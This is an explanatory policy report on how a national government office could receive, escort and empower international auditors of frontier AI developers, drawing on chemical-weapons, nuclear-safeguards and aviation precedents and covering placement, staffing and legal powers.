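# National Bodies That Host and Support International Audits of AI Developers

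## What a national host body does and why an international audit needs one

A national host body is a government office that receives, assists and answers to international auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) developers. In an international audit, auditors acting under an agreement between states check a developer's conduct or claims. The auditors come from an inspectorate, which may be an international organisation or the other state in a bilateral agreement. They visit frontier developers, the companies and state laboratories that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The host body tells the developer that auditors are coming, arranges their access, accompanies them while they work, protects secrets irrelevant to the audit, and makes sure that any faults they find are acted on.

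An international audit needs a national host body because agreements between states bind only states, and private companies build most frontier AI. A foreign auditor generally has no right to enter a company's premises, question its staff or read its records unless national law grants one. Without such a law, a developer that refuses an agreed audit breaks no rule that applies to it, even though its government is then in breach of the agreement. The government can do little more than ask the developer to cooperate unless it has a statute and an office to enforce it.

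An episode in October 2026 showed how much outside testers depend on a developer's home government, even when the countries are allies and the testing is voluntary. Washington had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced systems. It then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. In the meantime, Anthropic had stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* recounts, and the reversal came after lobbying by a British minister. These details come largely from one newspaper. Still, if an agreement had governed access, Britain could have cited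 its terms in a complaint to a designated office.

### Agreements in force and agreements on paper

No AI agreement in force requires a state to set up a host body. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents and to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet by November according to the White House statement covered by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classes both arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control and points out that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. The two presidents later reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military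 SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Inside the United States, six companies have promised to engage outside auditors under a White House accord, but the accord is voluntary and, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* observes, designates no federal agency to supervise it.

Some governments and scientists want firmer oversight. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In October, around 400 scientists followed with an open letter asking for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). Both appeals concern the international side of oversight.

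Draft treaties come closer to providing for a national host body, but do not quite do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants the development of superintelligence halted. The draft would prohibit very large training runs and put any sizeable cluster of AI chips under monitoring, with inspectors initially having continuous physical access to the chips. It places duties on "each Party", but its twenty definitions include no national body, and both organs of the coalition it would create, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body, are international. Signatories would also have to take domestic measures that enable verification of limits on research, according to MIRI's *Summary*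 (2026). In an earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article VII* has parties accept continuous on-site verification of chip use by an international agency, and *Article IX* says that "Parties will assist" in verifying the research limits, for which each party would still need an office to provide the assistance.

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the proposed treaty, states would observe a moratorium above one computing threshold and regulate AI nationally based on another. The nearest thing to a named national body appears in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, which describes a treaty with mandatory audits of models, information security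 and governance practices. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. The national institutes would therefore be on the auditing side, which leaves open who would receive the auditors.

### Audits, evaluations and the offices around them

People use "audit", "inspection" and "evaluation" loosely in AI policy, but a host has to provide different things for each. A model evaluation tests what a model can do and what it tends to do. Evaluators can often work from another country if the developer gives them access. In an inspection, inspectors visit a site to look at equipment and records and talk to staff. An audit compares a developer's claim with evidence from evaluations, inspections or both, and ends in a finding about what the developer did. For example, a developer might claim that it runs a fixed set of safety tests before every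 release and holds back any model that fails. A model could pass every evaluation even if the developer had skipped this procedure, and only an audit would reveal that.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". It lists four routes to verification: human-led audits, software mechanisms such as audit trails, hardware mechanisms, and protection for whistleblowers. According to the brief, current techniques cannot reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model to an outsider. Outsiders can check, now or soon, things such as how much computing power a developer uses and for what, where its training data came from, and whether it followed its own safety protocols. Much of the evidence is in company records and buildings, which is why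 access, and therefore a host, matters.

A host body would work beside the domestic AI regulator but has a different job. The regulator enforces the country's own rules for the country's own reasons, whereas the host body carries out a promise to other states. Neither the United States nor China has a regulator that could simply add this task. According to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no US federal law or rule requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the task force now designing a reporting mechanism is not a regulatory body. China has ample power over its technology companies but spreads oversight across the cyberspace administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and other agencies.

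An AI safety institute has technical skill but usually cannot compel companies to cooperate. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre, in the Commerce Department, at $15 million, and that of Britain's institute at nearly $90 million. In China, many of the best technical experts work in private research institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models or to examine its internal logs. Such an institute could advise or house a host body, but its expertise would not secure access if a company refused.

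The inspectorate, not the host body, asks the questions and reaches the finding. The host body's officials work for the state under audit but must also help its auditors, and this dual role causes much of the difficulty in designing the office.

### Three models from arms control

States have hosted foreign inspectors for decades, and most of what is known about doing so comes from three bodies of practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 parties, bans chemical weapons and subjects much of the civilian chemical industry to declaration and inspection. It is the closest of the three to AI because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit private plants as well as state-owned ones. Every party must have a National Authority, which is the OPCW's national counterpart.

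That duty comes from Article VII, whose text the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, back the prohibition with criminal law, and extend that law to its own citizens abroad. Paragraph 4 requires each party to "designate or establish a National Authority to serve as the national focal point" for liaison with the OPCW and other parties. Other paragraphs require the party to report its implementing laws, keep confidential what the OPCW shares in confidence, and assist the OPCW's Technical Secretariat. The article does not specify the office's powers, staff or place in government, so each state decides these for itself.

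The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) lists the National Authority among the baseline measures of national implementation, along with domestic laws that enact the convention's prohibitions. Article VI also requires states to adopt national measures ensuring that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes, which the OPCW calls another crucial requirement. According to India's explanation of its own implementing law, available through the legal database Indian Kanoon, India had to collect data continuously and against deadlines from industrial units across the country. It also had to be ready for routine inspections of declared facilities and short-notice inspections anywhere.

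Nuclear safeguards have a narrower purpose, which is to confirm that nuclear material in civilian use does not go into weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what states declare, in some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The national counterpart is a state system of accounting and control, which keeps the records of nuclear material that inspectors compare with their on-site measurements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older form of safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. States then strengthened the rules, and Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version. An AI host body could likewise do an excellent job of showing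 auditors around declared sites and still leave undeclared ones undetected.

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed treaties that limited their nuclear weapons and had each side check the other's compliance. The SALT I agreements needed no host because, as Baker describes, the two sides relied on satellites and presumably spies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and its successors in the START series added declarations and on-site inspection. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, opens with these inspections. The Utah site is the closer precedent for AI because Hercules was a private contractor.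 A 1987 agreement also created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, to handle messages between the governments. New START, the last treaty in the series, expired in February 2026.

### What the Uppsala data show

Two short analyses from Uppsala University examine which kind of inspector a host should expect. Both grew out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 with about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students. Both use a database from the university's Alva Myrdal Centre that records 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is a single arrangement for checking compliance, so one treaty can contribute several.

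In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted the mechanisms by who inspects and by whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%), the parties inspect each other. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 53% have the parties inspect each other, 26% use a body created by the treaty, and 21% use an existing outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add the last two shares to get 47.4% for inspection by an institution, about ten times the bilateral rate of 4.9%. Their explanation is that two states can manage mutual inspection but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political.

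Institutional bodies also run 9 of the 13 challenge verification mechanisms, though they run only 21% of all mechanisms. The best-known form is the challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where someone suspects a breach. According to Chennery and colleagues, institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other look more closely at particular items. If that pattern carried over, a host under a US-Chinese agreement would receive officials from the other government who would examine a few items in depth, and a host under a global treaty would receive international civil servants with access to more of the site. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, so their host would spend more of its time on cameras, seals and data links.

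These figures are limited evidence. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, with no explanation of the difference, although both analyse the same 99 mechanisms. Mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent observations, and only 13 are challenge mechanisms. The data describe what negotiators wrote down, not whether the inspections happened or caught anyone. Both analyses describe the inspector, the trigger and the access, but neither covers what the host state set up at home, which is the concern of this section. The teams also drew different recommendations from the same data. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements and government oversight of laboratories while building towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built organisation modelled on the OPCW, with continuous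 monitoring as its first layer and automatic triggers for some inspections.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why the analogy with AI is imperfect, one of which is dual use. Sarin has no civilian use, they write, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors must judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than check whether a substance is present. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers chemicals with large civilian markets, such as phosgene, and Baker lists tracking dual-use items across a whole country as a likely similarity between nuclear and AI verification. The real difference is the need for judgement, and a host body will not be much help to auditors if it cannot follow their technical arguments.

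Pay is another reason. OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The lower figures are for international inspectorates, but a host body paying civil service salaries would recruit from the same pool. The last reason is how fast AI changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection protocols still largely hold, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so any document that fixes how to audit a particular site would need frequent revision.

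Baker is cautiously optimistic about the nuclear parallel, provided certain conditions are met. He considers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, which are narrower in scope than an audit of a developer's conduct. He counts the lack of precedents and legal authorities among the main obstacles. Because all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones, he recommends starting with a limited system whose authorities states can extend later. His reasoning also supports setting up a host body's office, and passing its law, before the most demanding audits begin.

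### The functions of a host body, in the order an audit needs them

1. Find out whom the agreement covers. The body keeps a register of frontier developers and their sites and compiles the declaration, the state's formal statement of the sites, developers or activities that fall under the agreement. If it misses a site, auditors may have no reason to ask for it.

2. Turn the state's promise into duties on companies. Usually this takes a statute, with penalties, that lets the body order a developer to admit auditors and answer them.

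3. Settle who may come. Auditor acceptance is the procedure by which the host state agrees in advance to named auditors or objects to them, so that an argument about one person's background does not hold up an audit.

4. Agree on the ground rules for each important site. A facility agreement is a standing document that fixes how audits there proceed: which entrances, which systems, what equipment the auditors may bring.

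5. Receive the inspection notice and answer it on time. The notice is the formal message that an audit will take place, with its site, purpose, team and time of arrival. Someone with authority has to be on duty to read it, at weekends too.

6. Secure the evidence. The body issues a preservation order, a legal command to the company to keep records and systems unchanged from a stated moment. This matters more for AI than for most weapons, because deleting a log takes far less time than dismantling a production line.

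7. Bring the auditors and their equipment across the border and into the building, with visas, customs clearance and site passes ready.

8. Escort them and make the visit work. An escort is an official of the host state who accompanies the auditors, arranges access to people, records and machines, and writes down any disagreement while everyone still remembers it.

9. Protect secrets without defeating the audit. Managed access means negotiated limits on what auditors see, joined to a duty to answer their question by other means. An escort who covers a screen has to offer some other route to the fact that the auditors came to check.

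10. Follow up. The body passes the findings to the developer, makes sure that the developer corrects what is wrong and reports the correction to the inspectorate. When the state disputes a finding or has refused access, the host body has to give the reasons and take part in settling the matter.

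## Choosing the body's role, its place in government and its officials

The ten functions just listed apply when foreign auditors go to the developer and a national office supports them. States could instead have the national office audit the developers while an international organisation audits the office, or they could send joint teams. States have to choose between these arrangements before they choose a ministry or hire anyone, because auditing requires many more AI experts than hosting.

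### Hosting, certification or joint teams

Under the hosting design, which the OPCW uses, the inspectorate's own staff see the site and draw their own conclusions, so it does not have to rely on a government's opinion of its own companies. The host state has to trust foreign experts not to carry company secrets home. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) mentions a belief that states have used the IAEA to pick up technological secrets, and predicts the same temptation with AI. The inspectorate has to supply most of the experts. The host needs people who can follow an argument about a model evaluation, but they do not have to run the evaluation.

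Trager and colleagues propose an alternative they call jurisdictional certification, in which states would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Its members would first agree on minimum safety standards. Each state would then write the standards into its own law and have a domestic regulator apply them to local developers, and the organisation would check both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it. Other members would refuse to import products whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to sell it specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification, so that enforcement would continue unless states acted together to stop it. Most treaties instead rely on states acting together to enforce the rules.

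Relying on a domestic regulator appeals to a state with frontier developers because foreigners do not routinely enter the developers' premises. The regulator can also respond faster to a violation than an international body.

Aviation has worked roughly this way since January 1999, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began auditing governments because some seemed unable to carry out their safety oversight, according to SKYbrary's *ESIMS Cooperation with ICAO* (2024). Its auditors examine eight elements of a state's oversight system, which ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* calls building blocks: the basic law, detailed regulations, a functioning authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance and correcting safety problems. An auditor with a similar list for AI would ask a national regulator how many of its staff can read a training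 log, when they last visited each developer, and what was done about the last fault they found.

If ICAO's auditors doubt that a state can supervise its airlines, they can record a "Significant Safety Concern", but ICAO cannot ground aircraft, and other governments decide how to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, investigates whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its authority does not meet them, according to Trager and colleagues.

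An international body can certify a national regulator only if one exists. In August 2023 Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI states had begun to regulate, and they expected licensing and liability regimes within a few years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) made a similar assumption. It proposed an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor domestic regimes, and only states whose regimes the agency had certified would receive advanced chips. American rules gave the assumption some support at the time, because they required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. In late 2026 the United States has no frontier AI regulator for an international body to certify.

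The commercial penalty is also weakest against the countries where it matters most, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and American companies design most of the advanced chips. Losing access to the American market can ruin a small country's airline, but a government that refused products built on American AI would probably hurt its own economy first.

Frequency is a smaller problem. In the audit cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member state to host at least one. It then moved to continuous monitoring, partly through an online system. ICAO's *Safety Monitoring* lists 13 full audits for 2018, 15 missions to check on corrections and 20 remote checks. With some 190 member states, that rate gives each state a full audit about every fifteen years. That is far too slow for AI, but so few states have frontier developers that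 a small staff could visit each of those states every year.

Even certification needs a host, because an auditor has to visit a developer to check whether a regulator really inspects developers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho and colleagues, notes that ICAO and similar bodies sometimes check how states enforce their rules as well as whether they have adopted them. Trager and colleagues would also let the international organisation monitor companies directly, as a service to states that want it.

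The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is the main precedent for joint teams. Its inspectors are officials of the European Commission. They had been checking civilian nuclear material for well over a decade when the IAEA began inspecting the same plants in the 1970s, and for years the two inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment and laboratories and follow a rule of "one job, one person", although each inspectorate still reaches its own conclusion.

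Joint teams need competent inspectors on both sides, and each side must be willing to use the other's measurements. Euratom has some of that trust because it is regional. A Belgian Commission official who inspects a German plant has no national reason to protect it, a reassurance that a purely American or Chinese office could not offer. The nuclear accounting agency that Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991 is a closer parallel for two rivals. It sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants and works alongside the IAEA. The United States and China would need to be on much better terms over AI before they could found a similar agency.

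Hosting is therefore the only one of these three designs that doesn't require an institution the United States and China lack. It also lets them adopt either of the other two later. After a few years of accompanying auditors, the host office's staff will know how an audit works, and the state can then make them a regulator's inspectors or the national half of a joint team.

### Where states have put their chemical weapons offices

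States have put their National Authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention in very different parts of government.

India placed its office for the Chemical Weapons Convention in the Cabinet Secretariat. The Cabinet created the office by resolution on 29 April 1997, the day the convention came into force, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in an act of 2000. Because the Secretariat coordinates the ministries, the office's staff can expect any ministry to answer them. The office is also separate from the ministries that promote the chemical industry, though it presumably has to borrow chemists from elsewhere.

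Bangladesh ratified the convention in April 1997 but had no National Authority until an act of 2006 created one. The government first placed it under the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and later moved it to the Armed Forces Division of the Prime Minister's Office, where a lieutenant general chairs it. Placing the body in the military has practical advantages, since armed forces already employ staff with security clearances and keep someone on duty at night. This arrangement would suit AI less well, because armed forces are customers for frontier models and foreign auditors might suspect that an officer had an ulterior motive for refusing them access.

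In Finland, an institute called VERIFIN prepares the country's declarations to the OPCW and escorts its inspectors around Finnish chemical plants. VERIFIN is part of the University of Helsinki's chemistry department and is funded by the foreign ministry. It is also one of the laboratories that the OPCW has designated to test for chemical weapons, so the escorts can talk to the inspectors as fellow specialists. The arrangement depends on companies cooperating. A university institute has no rank in government, and it would struggle to get an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars to cooperate if the company preferred to wait for its lawyers.

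The United States divided the job between two departments. Executive Order 13128, which President Clinton signed in June 1999, made the State Department the lead agency and authorised the Commerce Department to write regulations for industry, obtain and execute warrants, and assist certain facilities. Diplomats therefore deal with The Hague, while companies deal with a department that knows industry. Setting this up took 32 months from the Senate's approval of ratification in April 1997. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and Commerce published its interim rule at the end of December 1999. If AI changes at the pace Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, a host body that took as long to set up would open with rules written for an earlier generation of models.

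These offices differ in too many other ways to rank their locations. But they suggest that a host body can manage without its own chemists, or without its own legal powers, if it can quickly get help from an agency that has them.

### Which AI bodies could host

The institution that houses an AI host body needs legal power over developers, or a parent department with that power. It also needs staff who can tell a good technical answer from an evasive one. Some of them need security clearances, because frontier models now bear on cyber operations and other classified subjects. The institution acts for the state, so it cannot be independent of the government, but it should be independent of anyone who promotes the AI industry or depends on the companies for money, products or access.

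Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the split between technical skill and legal power in Washington and Beijing the "expertise-authority gap," and Britain has the same gap.

The **UK AI Security Institute** has the technical skill, and many of its posts require clearance. But it has no statutory powers and sees a model only if the developer agrees, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it would be opening to inspection. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is also responsible for attracting AI investment, and the British government signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The institute would face a further conflict if its staff joined audits abroad, since the same people could be escorting auditors in London and demanding access in California. A small statutory office elsewhere in government,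 with technical staff on loan from the institute, would avoid most of these problems.

The American testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Asia Society considers it to have more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but these agreements are voluntary, and the centre cannot license a model or hold back a release.

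In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new director four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AP puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, while Delo reported $15 million.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both effects would matter to a host body. If a company contact refuses to open a door, the body's escort needs to be able to call a senior government official, but a foreign inspectorate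 will want to know whether the company can call the same official.

The centre's tools also raise a question of independence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that the centre developed with the company Scale AI, made up of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The partnership is not improper, but the centre would have to explain it before escorting auditors into Meta.

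The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, has more of the powers a host needs. It wrote the 1999 chemical weapons regulations, and its staff already accompany OPCW inspectors at private plants. It also administers export controls, which the department used in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Asia Society. The National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department, is the strongest candidate to handle clearance. It has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to assess Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment.

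An American host body could therefore copy the division of labour for chemicals. The State Department would receive the notices, as its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already does for other agreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security would run the visits, and CAISSI and the nuclear laboratories would lend experts. This arrangement would use existing powers and practices, but several agencies would have to act together within hours, so one official would need written authority to direct all of them during an audit.

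The president's new Super Intelligence Force could recommend such a plan but could hardly carry it out. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as an interagency group that coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its charter reportedly includes whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Any American host will also have to deal with secrecy about the standards, because auditors cannot easily check a developer against a standard they may not read. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and has not published it.

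**The EU AI Office.** The AI Office comes closest to combining skill with authority. It employs technical specialists and is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and fine the providers. But the Commission relies on the member states for security vetting, and EU law also leaves national security to them. The office has units that support AI research and adoption, so it promotes the industry it supervises. Its importance as a host is limited because few frontier developers do their main work in the EU. It would be better suited to joint teams, given the Commission's long experience with Euratom.

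**China's regulators.** The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most power over developers. Its filing system is the main route to approval for generative AI services, and the agency requires security assessments from companies that build foundational language models. Its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which ties AI regulation to control of information. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology already runs the country's work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it knows what hosting inspectors involves, but its main job is to develop Chinese industry. The foreign ministry would be the obvious contact for an inspectorate, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the other agencies.

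China's expert research institutes include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that tests no models itself, though it looks like a counterpart to the British and American institutes. No Chinese body therefore passes all four tests. Because ministries of similar rank will not readily take orders from one another, a Chinese host body would need a mandate from above the ministries, much as India's office has.

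### The officials and their decisions

Wherever the office is placed in government, auditors and developers need to know who can decide what. The inspectorate should have a current list of officials' names, direct telephone numbers and deputies. A workable office has six senior posts of its own and a counterpart at each developer.

| Official | Decisions | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Signs orders to developers; settles disagreements between colleagues; decides whether the state will contest or refuse a request | A permanent deputy head with the same power to sign |
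| Duty officer | Decides whether a message is a valid inspection notice, records its time of arrival and calls in the others | The next officer on the rota, on call at home |
| Lead escort | Runs the visit; assigns escorts; decides when to refer a dispute to the head | A second escort who attends the same briefings |
| Technical lead | Judges whether records are complete and whether a developer's answer meets the auditors' question | An engineer on loan from the national AI institute |
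| Security officer | Decides which secrets need protection and which equipment may enter | A cleared officer from another agency |
| Legal officer | Decides whether a request falls within the agreement and which law supports an order | A named lawyer in the justice ministry |
| Developer's counterpart | Opens rooms and systems, stops routine deletion of records and calls in staff | A second executive with equal authority |

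The deputies need the authority to act in their superiors' place. The American centre has had an acting director for months, and a host body in the same position might have nobody who could lawfully sign an order. The law that creates the office can prevent this by giving the deputy all the head's powers as soon as the post falls vacant. A deputy also takes over an audit if the technical lead used to work for the developer, a conflict that is common in a small profession.

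The security officer and the technical lead will often disagree, and they should. A security officer won't get into trouble for covering too many screens, so one who has the last word will tend to cover everything. The technical lead knows which screens the auditors need. The head should decide between them and record the reason, so that the inspectorate can challenge the decision later.

The developer's counterpart should be an executive with authority over engineering and security, because a public affairs manager may be unable to halt an automatic deletion job outside office hours. The company should tell the host body before the counterpart changes jobs or goes on leave.

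A host body can discover most failures of this kind with little effort by sending an unannounced test message on a Sunday night and checking that the duty officer answers and can reach the counterpart. Other faults take longer to notice. A technical lead who never questions a developer's explanations, for example, may lack the knowledge to do so or may hope to work for that developer.

### Staffing and pay

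Only the duty officer's post must be filled day and night, since the other officials can be on call. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,600 of them after holidays, sickness and training, so the duty post takes about 5.5 people. A post with ordinary office hours, 40 a week for 52 weeks, takes 1.3 people on the same assumption. The duty post and the office's five other senior posts therefore need about 12 people, not counting staff to escort auditors.

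The number of escorts depends on the agreement, but an invented example shows the scale. Suppose that six auditors visit for ten working days and split into pairs, and that each pair needs an escort and a technical officer for ten hours a day. One audit takes 600 staff hours, so ten audits a year take 6,000, which is less than four people work in a year. But each visit needs six people on site at once, so the office needs six people for this work, which brings its total staff to 18. If two developers might receive auditors in the same fortnight, it needs 24.

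Pay is a harder problem than staff numbers. According to figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, even the lowest-paid senior engineer at a frontier developer earns almost four times as much as the best-paid international inspector. If four of the 18 staff were such engineers, paid $500,000 each, the bottom of their range, they would cost $2 million. The other 14 would cost about $1.8 million at $130,000 each, the top of the inspectors' range. The total of about $3.8 million is still well under half of what the United States gives CAISSI. A government can afford that, but its civil service pay scale may not let a technical officer earn more than the head of the office. In that case, it would need a statutory exception or a separate scale.

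The office can also hire fewer of these people. Many audit questions concern access logs, purchase records, data centre equipment and whether staff followed a procedure. Forensic accountants, network engineers and former safety inspectors can answer these, and the AI industry competes less for them. Staff on loan from national laboratories or an AI institute can do some of the remaining work. A national office can also offer permanent careers, which the OPCW cannot. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives experienced people out.

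Borrowing engineers from the developers themselves would be quick and cheap, but company employees would then be working for both the office and the developers being audited. Recruiting people who have left a developer is more defensible, and hard to avoid with so few experts available. CAISI's director was dismissed after four days, which shows how exposed such a recruit can be. Clear rules would protect both the recruit and the office. The rules could require new officials to sell any shares in AI companies, stay out of audits of a former employer for two years, and observe a waiting period before joining any developer where the office has hosted auditors. The waiting period should be paid, since an unpaid one would discourage the engineers the office most needs.

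## Legal powers over developers and duties to auditors

The office's engineers and lawyers can do little for a foreign auditor until a statute lets them give orders to developers. The United States and Britain passed such statutes for chemical weapons inspectors. The American statute is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now a chapter of *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, and the British one is the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. No law yet gives a national office equivalent powers for AI audits, though several AI laws contain some of the necessary provisions.

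### The powers one by one

Auditors can plan visits only to sites they know about, so the host body needs a power to require declarations. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who makes, uses or trades chemicals covered by the convention must keep records and send reports to the government, which passes on the minimum that the OPCW needs. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets the minister make regulations that require people of a given description to identify themselves. An AI law could likewise require every company with more than a stated number of advanced chips to identify itself. Failing to do so would be an offence that the host body could prosecute.

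A power of entry lets auditors check what they cannot check from abroad, such as how many machines a data centre holds or whether staff follow a written procedure. Both chemical weapons laws provide this power, in different ways.

Most evidence about a developer's conduct is in its records, and a power to inspect premises may not cover them. American inspections can cover records, files and processes, but only those "within the premises inspected". An AI developer may keep its logs on a cloud provider's servers in another state or country. The British law handles this better because the minister can serve a notice on any person demanding information that the convention requires, wherever that person keeps it. The notice can also cover events before the law came into force. An audit of a release decision would need that, since the tests behind the decision may predate the law.

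Neither chemical weapons law expressly compels employees to answer questions. Britain comes close by making it an offence to refuse, without a reasonable excuse, an escort's request that would help the inspection. A stronger model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board can require testimony from anyone associated with a registered accounting firm. If they refuse, it can bar them from the profession. AI auditors will need a similar power, because developers don't always write down why they released a model.

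Section 12 of the British law comes closest to a preservation order. A minister who suspects that equipment is a chemical weapons production facility can forbid its holder to part with it, alter it or use it before a stated date. For an AI audit, the order should not depend on suspicion, because a routine audit starts without any. It should also forbid deletion and alteration but let the developer keep using its systems, since switching off a commercial model for a fortnight would cost far more than the audit.

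Foreign auditors need their own legal right of entry. A law that lets national officials enter a building does not let them bring other people, and a developer's lawyers could object if they did. Both chemical weapons laws therefore give the right of inspection to the international team itself.

The last power is to punish refusal. The American law sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000, before adjustment for inflation, for each day that someone impedes an inspection, and up to a year in prison for doing so knowingly. A company that impeded an inspection for a year could owe about $9 million, roughly the annual pay of 18 senior engineers at the bottom of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give. A frontier developer could treat that as a business expense. The more useful sanctions are a court order to comply, which the American law also provides, and personal liability. Under the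 British law, a director is also guilty if they consent to the company's offence or their neglect causes it.

### Consent and warrants in the American law

When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announces a routine inspection, the U.S. Code requires the State Department to give the site's owner and operator written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible afterwards. The notice must state the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the dates and the inspectors' names. If officials cannot find anyone to hand it to, they can post it at the gate.

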